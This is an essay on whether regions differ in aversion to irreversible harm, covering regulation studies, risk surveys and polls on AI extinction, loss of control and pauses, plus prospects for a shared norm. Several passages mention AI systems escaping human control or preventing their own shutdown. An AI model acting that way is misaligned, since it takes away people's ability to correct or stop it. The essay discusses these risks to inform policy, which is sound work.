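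An expanded version of this study appeared in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which Wiener edited with Michael Rogers, James Hammitt and Peter Sand. In a summary with the same title, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) conclude that claims of a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes. The book also contains a dozen case studies, which Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues describe in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), a reply to critics. Europe became more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more precautionary about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, tobacco smoke and terrorism.

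Vogel objected that he had been writing about important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues rechecked their sample and found that businesses had helped cause at least 80 of the 100 risks. These included all five complete reversals, which still made up only about 6% of the business-related risks. On importance, they pointed out that tobacco and fine particles arguably do more damage to health than any other risks in either book, and American rules had become stricter on both.

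That reply is less convincing for permanent harm. The study weighted every risk equally, so a rule change on a global danger counted no more than one on a minor danger. Someone who thinks lasting damage to the climate is far worse than any number of treatable illnesses would give climate change much more weight, and Europe did become stricter on climate change. Europe's relative shift was also largest for risks to nature, at 0.19, compared with 0.07 for health and 0.05 for safety. But risks to nature include oil spills and acid rain as well as species loss, and nobody scored the 100 risks for permanence.

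The method also made a finding of no difference more likely. Hammitt and colleagues scored a tie whenever they lacked information, which they did in every year for 12 risks. They had more trouble finding European rules than American ones, partly because of language, and they compared written rules rather than their enforcement. These problems could hide a modest gap between Europe and the United States, but they are less likely to hide one as large as Lamy described.

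### What laws reveal about the public

Even a perfect comparison of laws would be an indirect measure of what people fear. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five reasons why the two sides might regulate a risk differently:

- each had fitted its rules to its own circumstances;
- their political systems differed;
- their citizens perceived the risk differently;
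- one side wanted to protect its industries from foreign competition;
- their legal systems differed.

None of these fully explained the pattern, and only the third is directly about public perceptions. A ban on imported beef from hormone-treated cattle, for example, may please worried shoppers, but it also suits farmers who would otherwise compete with the imports.

Regulation does not always follow the political mood. In Hammitt and colleagues' scores, American rules became stricter relative to European ones during the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan was president, although his administration is not usually associated with strict regulation. European rules later became relatively stricter, which Vogel attributed partly to changes in public opinion. Wiener and colleagues thought that particular crises, and the officials and institutions that dealt with them, explained more than any broad national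 approach.

No government can take precautions against every harm, because preventing one harm can increase another. A ban on the insecticide DDT, for example, can protect wildlife but let malaria spread. Governments therefore have to decide which harms to prevent first, and Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is one proposal for how to decide. As a result, a region's laws may show which harms it prioritizes better than they show how cautious it is overall.

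### Risk taking and patience in 76 countries

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the Global Preference Survey, which questioned about 80,000 people in 2012. The samples were representative of 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population.

To measure risk taking, interviewers offered five imaginary choices between a sure payment and a draw with a 50% chance of a larger sum and a 50% chance of nothing. They raised the sure payment each time a person chose the draw and lowered it each time the person chose the payment, which narrowed down the amount that the person considered as good as the draw. Someone who would accept 100 instead of a 50% chance of 300 is averse to risk, because the draw is worth 150 on average. Participants also rated their own willingness to take risks.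 The survey measured patience in a similar way, with choices between money today and more money in 12 months.

The table gives regional averages in standard deviations from the world average.

| Region | Risk taking | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| South America | −0.03 | −0.21 |
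| South and East Asia | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 | 0.49 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.12 |

People in the United States, Canada and Australia were more willing to take risks than Western Europeans, which somewhat supports the stereotype, but the difference was only 0.26 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from those three countries would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen Western European about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Asia's average was almost the same as Western Europe's. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East, regions that the stereotype leaves out.

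Falk and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between individuals lies between countries:

$$\text{share between countries} = \frac{\text{variance of country averages}}{\text{variance of country averages} + \text{average variance within countries}}$$

Differences between countries accounted for 9.0% of the variation in risk taking and 13.5% of the variation in patience, so most of the variation was between people in the same country. Some of that variation is noise, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Under a pessimistic assumption about this noise, the true shares for differences between countries would be about three times as large, roughly 27% and 40%. Falk and colleagues are confident that these differences account for no more than half the variation in any of the traits they measured.

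Willingness to gamble for money differs from willingness to risk a permanent loss, and nobody in these choices could lose anything they already had. A permanent loss does much of its damage in the distant future, but patience about money may be a poor measure of how much people care about that damage. Someone who wants their own money now may still care a great deal about what happens to their grandchildren.

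### Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance

Another measure that people use to compare national attitudes to risk is the uncertainty avoidance index, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from surveys of IBM employees. Its name suggests a fear of risk, but its four questions concern other things:

- how often people feel nervous or tense;
- how they would describe their health;
- whether someone can be a good manager without a precise answer to every question;
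- whether employees should ever break a company's rules.

*The 6D model of national culture*, on Hofstede's website, defines uncertainty avoidance by how well a society tolerates uncertainty and ambiguity, and says it "has nothing to do with risk avoidance". Someone who dislikes ambiguity may even find an irreversible choice more attractive because it settles the question for good, while someone who is comfortable with uncertainty may be happy to wait.

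Countries' scores on the index don't split neatly by region either. In *Uncertainty Avoidance and Masculinity*, a chart of Hofstede's results from 1983, Denmark and Singapore scored low, for example, while Greece and Japan scored high.

In the Global Preference Survey, people in countries with higher scores on Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index tended to be less willing to take risks (a correlation of −.38 across 62 countries), but the index left about 86% of the variation between countries unexplained. In *The conceptual difference really matters*, Alipour (2019) compared the index with the GLOBE project's measure of the same name, using data on companies in 44 countries. Hofstede's index predicted less risk taking by companies, but the GLOBE measure did not.

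Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty avoidance exists outside IBM. *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2014) found a close match between the original scores and new European data (*r* = .81), but that correlation covered only 17 countries. Minkov later criticized the model, writing in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017) that nobody had ever fully replicated it. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2020) then used survey answers from more than 50,000 people in 47 countries. The questions meant to measure uncertainty avoidance did not cluster together and were unrelated to Hofstede's scores, so Minkov and Kaasa concluded that the dimension was an artefact of the IBM data. The larger and more diverse sample is the better evidence,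 so the index is a poor basis for claims about how cautious whole regions are.

### The same fears about different hazards

Researchers have repeated the studies of dread and unknown risk in Canada, France, Hong Kong, Hungary, Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Sweden. Weber and Ancker (2010) report in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* that people's ratings had much the same two dimensions everywhere, but that the positions of particular hazards on those dimensions differed.

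Americans considered unfamiliar, high-tech hazards the most serious, while Hungarians worried more about everyday ones such as driving. Japanese students, unlike American students, thought of nuclear hazards as old and well known, perhaps because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Students in Hong Kong rated illegal drugs as more dangerous than Americans did, though the city had just run a public campaign about heroin. These differences seem to reflect what each country had recently lived through or heard about more than any lasting attitude to danger.

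There may be deeper differences in how people judge risk. Weber and Ancker describe a study in which Bontempo and colleagues asked security analysts and business students from the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Taiwan to rate how risky some lotteries were. The Dutch and American ratings depended more on the probability of losing, while the Hong Kong and Taiwanese ratings depended more on the size of the possible loss. If the same were true of disasters, people in Hong Kong and Taiwan might be more alarmed by a tiny chance of human extinction. But the study involved only money, and nobody appears to have tested whether the pattern extends to disasters.

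Weber and Hsee asked people in China, Germany, Poland and the United States how risky some financial investments were and what they would pay for them. Chinese participants saw the least risk and would pay the most, while Americans saw the most risk and would pay the least. The national differences in price disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, so people in the four countries were equally willing to bear a risk they perceived as the same size.

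Their explanation is the "cushion hypothesis". In a society with close family and social ties, someone who loses money can expect relatives and friends to help, so the loss really is less serious. The hypothesis predicts that the difference will disappear when nobody else can make up the loss. To test this, Hsee and Weber gave Chinese and American participants three choices between a safe option and a risky one. The participants chose between savings and shares, between a safe and a provocative topic for a term paper, and between a pain reliever with a moderate effect and one whose effect could be strong or weak. The Chinese participants took significantly more risk than the Americans only in the choice about money.

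This result is especially relevant to irreversible harm because a loss that a person's family can repay is in effect reversible for that person. If cultures differ mainly in how well they cushion losses, they should differ least over losses that nobody can repair, such as human extinction, which would leave no relatives to help.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In the Global Preference Survey, people were more willing to take risks in countries with strong family ties (a correlation of .34 across 49 countries), as the hypothesis predicts. But risk taking was not correlated with a country's individualism (−.01 across 62 countries), and China, Japan and South Korea were consistently averse to risk. The survey's representative samples are a better guide to average Chinese attitudes than business students are. The survey can't show whether differences shrink when a loss is permanent,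 because its questions covered only money and risk in general.

### Whom people believe

People in the same country can also disagree sharply about which dangers are real. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky theorized that people fear whatever threatens their idea of a good society. Weber and Ancker describe three of the outlooks that researchers have tried to measure. Hierarchists, who value social order and group loyalty, tend to trust the experts in charge of technology and to worry more about social deviance. Individualists tend to see risk as an opportunity. Egalitarians distrust technologies that could harm the poor or the environment. Critics consider these categories too rigid and question whether the standard questionnaire measures them well.

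The American law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues built on this theory in research on cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's values. In one experiment, which The Journalist's Resource summarises, participants judged whether a supposed scientist was an expert. When he said that carrying concealed firearms was highly risky, 80% of participants who favoured equality and collective responsibility accepted him as an expert, compared with 23% of those who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility.

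Few people can judge for themselves whether a loss is permanent, so they rely on specialists to tell them whether a fishery will recover or an ice sheet can still be saved. Two people who are equally averse to irreversible harm may support opposite policies if they trust different specialists.

Trust in institutions may have a similar effect across countries. Weber and Ancker cite a study of Sweden, Spain, France and the United Kingdom in which people who trusted institutions less saw greater risks, though the relationship was fairly weak. In Fairbrother and colleagues' surveys, trust also predicted support for policies to help future generations. A cautious law might therefore reflect citizens' fear of a technology, or only their distrust of the companies selling it.

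No study appears to have measured whether people in some regions are more averse to irreversibility itself than people in others. Indirect evidence suggests that people in different regions differ mainly in which harms they notice and whom they trust to prevent them. The best evidence comes from Chinese and American participants, who differed in their choices about money but not about grades or pain relief, although such small choices are weak evidence of attitudes toward catastrophes.

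Governments may agree fairly easily on a rule against irreversible harm and then argue about what it covers. Europe and the United States both accepted the wording of the Rio Declaration, yet Europe is much stricter about genetically modified food. Europeans may be more likely to believe that modified crops could do lasting damage. Wiener and Rogers suggest that Europeans may instead see such food as unnatural, in which case the dispute may have little to do with permanence. Weber and Ancker reply that this would not explain why Americans see the same food differently.

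## Public opinion on permanent outcomes of AI

Pollsters often ask about AI but seldom about irreversible outcomes, such as human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or a small group's permanent hold on power. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, lists only eight under extinction risk from AI. Three measure concern, all in one country, and five measure perceived risk, in two countries.

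Polls also tend to blur three attitudes: general worry about AI, the belief that it will probably cause a permanent disaster, and the judgment that nobody should risk such a disaster whatever the benefit. A translator who expects to lose her job may be very worried about AI and still find talk of extinction ridiculous. Her neighbour may put the chance of extinction at 1% and consider even that unacceptable. Only the neighbour has a protected value that would support an absolute ban.

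### General worry in many countries

Evidence from China, India, Africa and Latin America is mostly about general worry. For its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Participants said whether products and services that use AI make them nervous, and separately whether they make them excited.

| Country | Nervous | Excited |
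|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67% | 26% |
| United States | 64% | 33% |
| India | 63% | 79% |
| Great Britain | 62% | 29% |
| South Africa | 53% | 68% |
| Mexico | 51% | 63% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 76% |
| Brazil | 41% | 52% |
| Germany | 41% | 37% |
| China | 40% | 83% |
| Japan | 31% | 47% |
| Average of 32 countries | 50% | 51% |

People can be nervous and excited at the same time. The two figures for India add up to 142%, so at least 42% of the Indian participants were both.

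The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, instead asks people whether their concern or their excitement is stronger. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* that across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, although Brazilians in the Ipsos survey a year later were more often excited than nervous.

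Two reports from September 2026 also appear to conflict, but both could be right, since someone can like using AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published six days earlier, describes a pessimistic Pew survey, also of 37 countries.

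Differences between samples also make the results harder to interpret. In the Ipsos survey, 82% of Indians said they had a good understanding of what AI is, compared with 69% of Americans. But Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that Pew's 2025 survey found lower awareness of AI in countries such as India and Kenya than in rich ones. Either Ipsos reached better-informed Indians than Pew did, or Indians rate their own understanding more generously than Americans do.

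People outside the West worry about AI. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. But those respondents could have been worried about anything from unemployment to extinction.

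People's general worry about AI doesn't reliably indicate how they feel about irreversible harm. Chinese participants in the Ipsos survey were two and a half times as likely as Americans to be excited about AI, but in Coleman and colleagues' studies, almost the same share of people in the two countries thought that human extinction would be bad. People who are excited about AI may not expect it to kill anyone.

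### Whether AI will end humanity

American pollsters have asked about extinction more directly, and their results range from 27% to 73%. The lowest figure comes from a poll by the magazine *The Argument*, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The highest comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey, and Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* gives the survey's dates. Public First ran another survey for the news site Politico. Express News (2026), a Pakistani outlet, reports its sample size, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik reports its results in *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026). The oldest of the three surveys is by YouGov, from 2023.

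| Poll | Date | Sample | Topic of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| *The Argument* | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
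| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The highest and lowest figures show how much wording can matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes the Quinnipiac question in full: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A person who gives extinction a 5% chance can truthfully answer "very concerned" to this question, but would have to say no when *The Argument* asks whether extinction is likely. "Could potentially threaten" is also a lower bar than extinction, because humanity can survive a threat. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans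 believe there is a risk, which is reasonable as long as "a risk" includes very small ones.

Wording may not explain the whole gap, because Quinnipiac's poll came about three months later. In early September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly, and another prominent safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. The news may have alarmed people. But Ready Research found a similar pattern in its collection, where agreement averaged 54% for questions about concern over extinction and 28% for questions about perceived risk. A pollster could isolate the effect of wording by giving each question to a random half of the same sample.

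Yahoo News found that 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, about twice the share who told *The Argument* that extinction was likely. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and some people may take it to include a collapse that leaves survivors. If so, the 53% includes both people who expect a permanent loss and people who expect a terrible but recoverable one.

In the Politico poll's American sample, 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% thought it existed but was small, and 7% denied it. A headline could therefore give 17%, 63% or 78%, depending on which answers the journalist adds together. The 17% may be too high, because careless answers can inflate extreme responses in online polls. Roser excludes polls that anyone can sign up for, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust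 is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

Politico also polled five other countries. According to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, between 55% and 65% of people in the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France rated the risk as moderate or greater, while 22% to 33% thought it very low or non-existent. Answers were similar across the six countries, but all are rich Western democracies. There appears to be no comparable poll from China, India, Africa or Latin America.

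People who expect extinction do not necessarily treat it as urgent. In *The Argument*'s poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. About 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Voters could also name only two issues, and someone who cannot pay the rent may have used both on the economy. Similarly, Coleman and colleagues' participants ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues.

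### Losing control, and who would have it

People could lose control of AI permanently without dying out. In the Yahoo News survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, while 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

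Neither result shows that people expect the loss of control to be permanent. A company might lose control of an AI system for a week and then shut it down, but the loss would be irreversible if the system could prevent anyone from ever shutting it down.

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same about protecting workers. Some lost jobs can come back, so this is not evidence that people were singling out a permanent harm. Far fewer people considered technological innovation (about half) or competition with China (slightly less than half) highly important.

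Polls provide even less evidence about attitudes toward permanent concentration of power. The closest evidence is that 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI doing so. Also, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents who distrust those leaders might worry that they will rule forever, or only that they will sell personal data. To distinguish between these concerns, a pollster would have to ask about a government or company that nobody could ever remove from power.

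### Whether any benefit would justify the risk

Many people want AI development to slow down, but few polls test whether they would refuse to risk a permanent disaster whatever the benefit. When Quinnipiac offered four views on what American AI companies should do, the most popular was to slow down (47%), while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development.

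The stricter Quinnipiac option would stop AI development only until someone can evaluate the danger. A person with no special dislike of permanent harm could support such a pause for its option value. Someone who rejected the risk absolutely would still oppose resuming development if an evaluation put the chance of extinction at 1%.

Across the six countries in Politico's poll, 45% to 51% thought that AI had advanced far enough, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful systems for their benefits. Vesti.az reports that the first group favoured a slowdown, but Sputnik reports that it favoured a pause, so it is unclear how strong a measure people endorsed. Among American respondents, 43% would accept falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% would accept the risk to keep the lead. The question did not test whether a larger benefit would change either group's mind.

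More specific questions also leave it unclear whether people object to the permanence of AI's outcomes. Mousicos reports that 58% of voters in Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey opposed companies building superintelligence. Some of them may see no benefit in it. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, which found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. Someone who rejects superintelligence because the promised future looks unpleasant might accept it if it offered a future they wanted.

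AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters favoured required safeguards over both a ban and no regulation. The poll paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, and surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, according to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The institute campaigns on AI safety, so its finding that a ban was less popular is more convincing than it would be from an opponent of regulation.

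Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults interviewed from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, published the survey and concluded in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that people see AI's promise but are wary of unchecked progress towards systems that rival or exceed top human experts. That title combines regulation and prohibition, which are very different demands, since a person who wants regulation may be content for companies to build such systems under supervision.

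British respondents also favour safety in some trade-offs and not others. Diffusion surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 for its *UK AI Compass Report*. On the four issues with the clearest results, which included copyright and child safety, between three and seven times as many people chose the stricter position as the looser one. Respondents were almost evenly divided on digital identity and on sharing health service data. None of these issues involves a loss on the scale of extinction, but the results suggest that Britons consider what they would get in return.

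Pollsters could test whether permanence affects opposition to AI by describing a project with a one in a thousand chance of permanently ending human control, and offering the three answers that psychologists use to detect protected values. Half the sample could instead read that humans would regain control after 20 years. If more people rejected the permanent version outright, permanence would be part of the reason, although a permanent loss of control is also a larger harm than a temporary one. Some researchers have found absolute opposition to uses such as AI art, but that does not show how people would answer this question. The seven-country results on banning risky technologies do not show it either, because those participants judged arguments for a ban rather than the ban itself.

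### Different politics, similar policies

American liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about whether to fear human extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while that of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

Support for regulating AI does not seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that people backed six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. It also tried to persuade them to worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences in its June survey as negligible.

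This is consistent with an overlapping consensus, but people's reasons for supporting a rule could affect what they want it to cover. A voter who backs safety standards to protect children might be satisfied once chatbots are safe for children, while a voter who fears extinction would want the standards to also cover systems that children don't use.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

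In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people attending a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the talk was based on. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk. The surveys included a statement that two earlier polls had used with the same wording, and Kestin and Soares compared their results with those polls.

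| Who answered | Date | Number of people | Agreed with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American voters, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, beforehand | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same audience, afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The question was worded identically each time, but it was put to different groups on different dates, so these figures do not show that agreement rose from 70% to 93% in under three years. The national poll was meant to represent American voters, while the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book on extinction. The undergraduates also answered later than the national sample, yet a far smaller share of them agreed. Only four undergraduates were among the 89 people at the talk, so the two Harvard samples had little in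 common apart from the university.

People can also agree with the statement and still accept some risk, because mitigating a risk means reducing it and a priority can compete with other priorities. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement without promising to stop building more powerful systems. The 70% figure therefore measures support for taking the risk of extinction seriously, not for refusing any such risk whatever the benefit.

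The Harvard survey included a rare question that mentioned permanence, asking for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. In 2023, 1,321 AI specialists answered almost the same question, giving a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Only the Harvard audience was told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Both groups gave a single figure for extinction and disempowerment, so their answers do not show which they considered more likely.

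After the talk, the audience's median estimate rose to the 60–80% range. Most people (61%) did not change their answers, but of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Some of the newcomers may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though they answered anonymously. If a one-hour talk can change people's estimates this much, a poll taken just after frightening news may poorly predict what they will think a year later.

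### What governments said in November 2026

Governments have also begun to speak of irreversible loss. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

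The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced systems already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

President Trump, by contrast, told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

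These statements show what governments are willing to say, not what their publics believe. The two plainly differ in the United States. Less than two months before Trump's speech, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The comparison is not yet possible in China. Ipsos found Chinese participants more excited about AI than those in any other country it surveyed, but it did not ask them whether AI might escape human control or whether any benefit would justify that risk.

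## Whether shared intuitions can support a shared norm

The British and Chinese warnings of November 2026 sound alike, although the two governments share little political philosophy. The hope that such governments and their citizens could agree on a rule for AI rests on a short argument:

1. Most people, whatever their culture, judge an irreversible catastrophe to be especially bad.
2. People can support the same rule without sharing their reasons for it.
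3. So people from rival moral traditions could agree to rule out any use of AI that would cause such a catastrophe.

The surveys do not fully support the first step. Most participants called extinction bad, but few found it *uniquely* bad without prompting. The argument still works without the word "especially", because a rule against killing everyone requires only that people think killing everyone is bad enough to forbid. But a rule based on the deaths does not cover permanent outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a dictatorship that no one can ever remove.

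### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the second step its best-known defence. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1989) argued that citizens of a free society may agree on a political conception of justice even though they will go on holding different religious and moral views. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics who accept Rawls's principles because of their natural law tradition and secular humanists who accept much the same principles for other reasons.

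In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, each party thinks the rule is right by its own standards and so has a reason to keep it when the balance of power shifts. He distinguished this from a truce, which enemies sign because neither can win, and which either may break once it can win. A country that accepted limits on AI only because it was behind in the race would have agreed to a truce.

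Sunstein doubted that people who disagree about so much would find common ground in abstractions. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people settle on an outcome and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory open. For example, three people can support the same law protecting endangered species, one because humans have obligations to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

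People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. As Sunstein notes, they know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. American legislators have set up agencies by requiring that regulation be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety" and leaving others to decide what that means. Governments similarly agreed on the phrase "serious or irreversible damage" in the Rio Declaration without settling what it meant.

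Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about cases can agree on abstractions, and Sunstein in the reverse. Applied to AI, Rawls's approach might produce the principle that no generation may take away the future of those that follow. Sunstein's might start with a rule that no company may run a system it cannot shut down. The rule is easier to enforce, and a government can see what it would be giving up. However, Sunstein had in mind judges, who reason by analogy from earlier cases, and there are no earlier cases of human extinction.

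### When delay also costs lives

Precaution can cause irreversible harm. If AI would speed up the search for a cancer treatment, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die during a pause in its development. A principle that forbade all irreversible harm would seem to forbid both pausing development and continuing it.

Sunstein raised this problem for environmental policy, where he thought regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks of their own. It also cannot recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, so some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to spend less on cutting emissions for now.

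The best reply is to compare the losses. Suppose a pause costs *L* lives a year for *d* years and lowers the probability of extinction by *p*, in a world of *N* people. Counting only people alive today, the pause saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

$$pN > Ld$$

If a one-year pause would lead to a million deaths in a world of eight billion people, *p* has to be more than 1 in 8,000 to justify the pause. People who accept this formula could still disagree about the pause if some think it would make AI much safer and others think it would achieve nothing, but their dispute would be about the facts.

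This reply treats extinction as a very large number of deaths and gives its permanence no extra weight. A defender of a special rule can add that survivors can end a mistaken pause and learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The patients' deaths are just as final for them, but humanity can still correct its mistakes. This distinction fails if AI would have prevented another catastrophe that kills everyone, such as an engineered pandemic, because the rule's supporters would then have to compare one chance of extinction with another.

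Sunstein still supported precaution despite this problem. He concluded that the permanent losses from climate change justify the permanent costs of cutting emissions. He also compared his principle to the rule for preliminary injunctions, which American courts use to stop an action before a full trial. The plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely and that the harm would be serious. A norm for AI could have the same two conditions, so that it would not apply to most of the permanent losses that any large change brings.

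### Different people, different losses

People could all sign a declaration against irreversible harm and still disagree about the first case it is applied to. A speaker of a small language may fear that it will die out because AI assistants work only in larger ones. To her, this is the kind of loss the declaration should prevent, while an official in the capital may see it as an ordinary consequence of progress. A believer who expects God to end the world and replace it with a better one may not regard even that end as a loss.

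Sunstein's work suggests naming specific cases instead of using the general phrase. A treaty could, for example, prohibit releasing a pathogen designed by AI without defining irreversibility. The treaty would also apply only to what people do, so believers could sign it without giving up any doctrine. Many people who think God decides when each person will die still support laws against murder.

But a shorter list leaves out some people's concerns. If the treaty covers extinction but not the loss of languages, it protects the speaker of the small language against a disaster she may consider unlikely, but not against the one she expects. She might reasonably suspect that powerful countries based the list on their own fears. Permanent political power is even harder to include, because a ruling party that intends to govern forever may call that stability. Negotiators would probably find the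 widest agreement on extinction, but a treaty limited to extinction would omit outcomes that many people would find nearly as bad.

### Whether a biased intuition can justify anything

If people reject a risky technology mainly because of status quo bias or omission bias, their agreement is poor evidence that the technology is wrong. A shared bias can lead everyone to the same mistake, as an optical illusion can. Tools such as the reversal test can help detect these biases.

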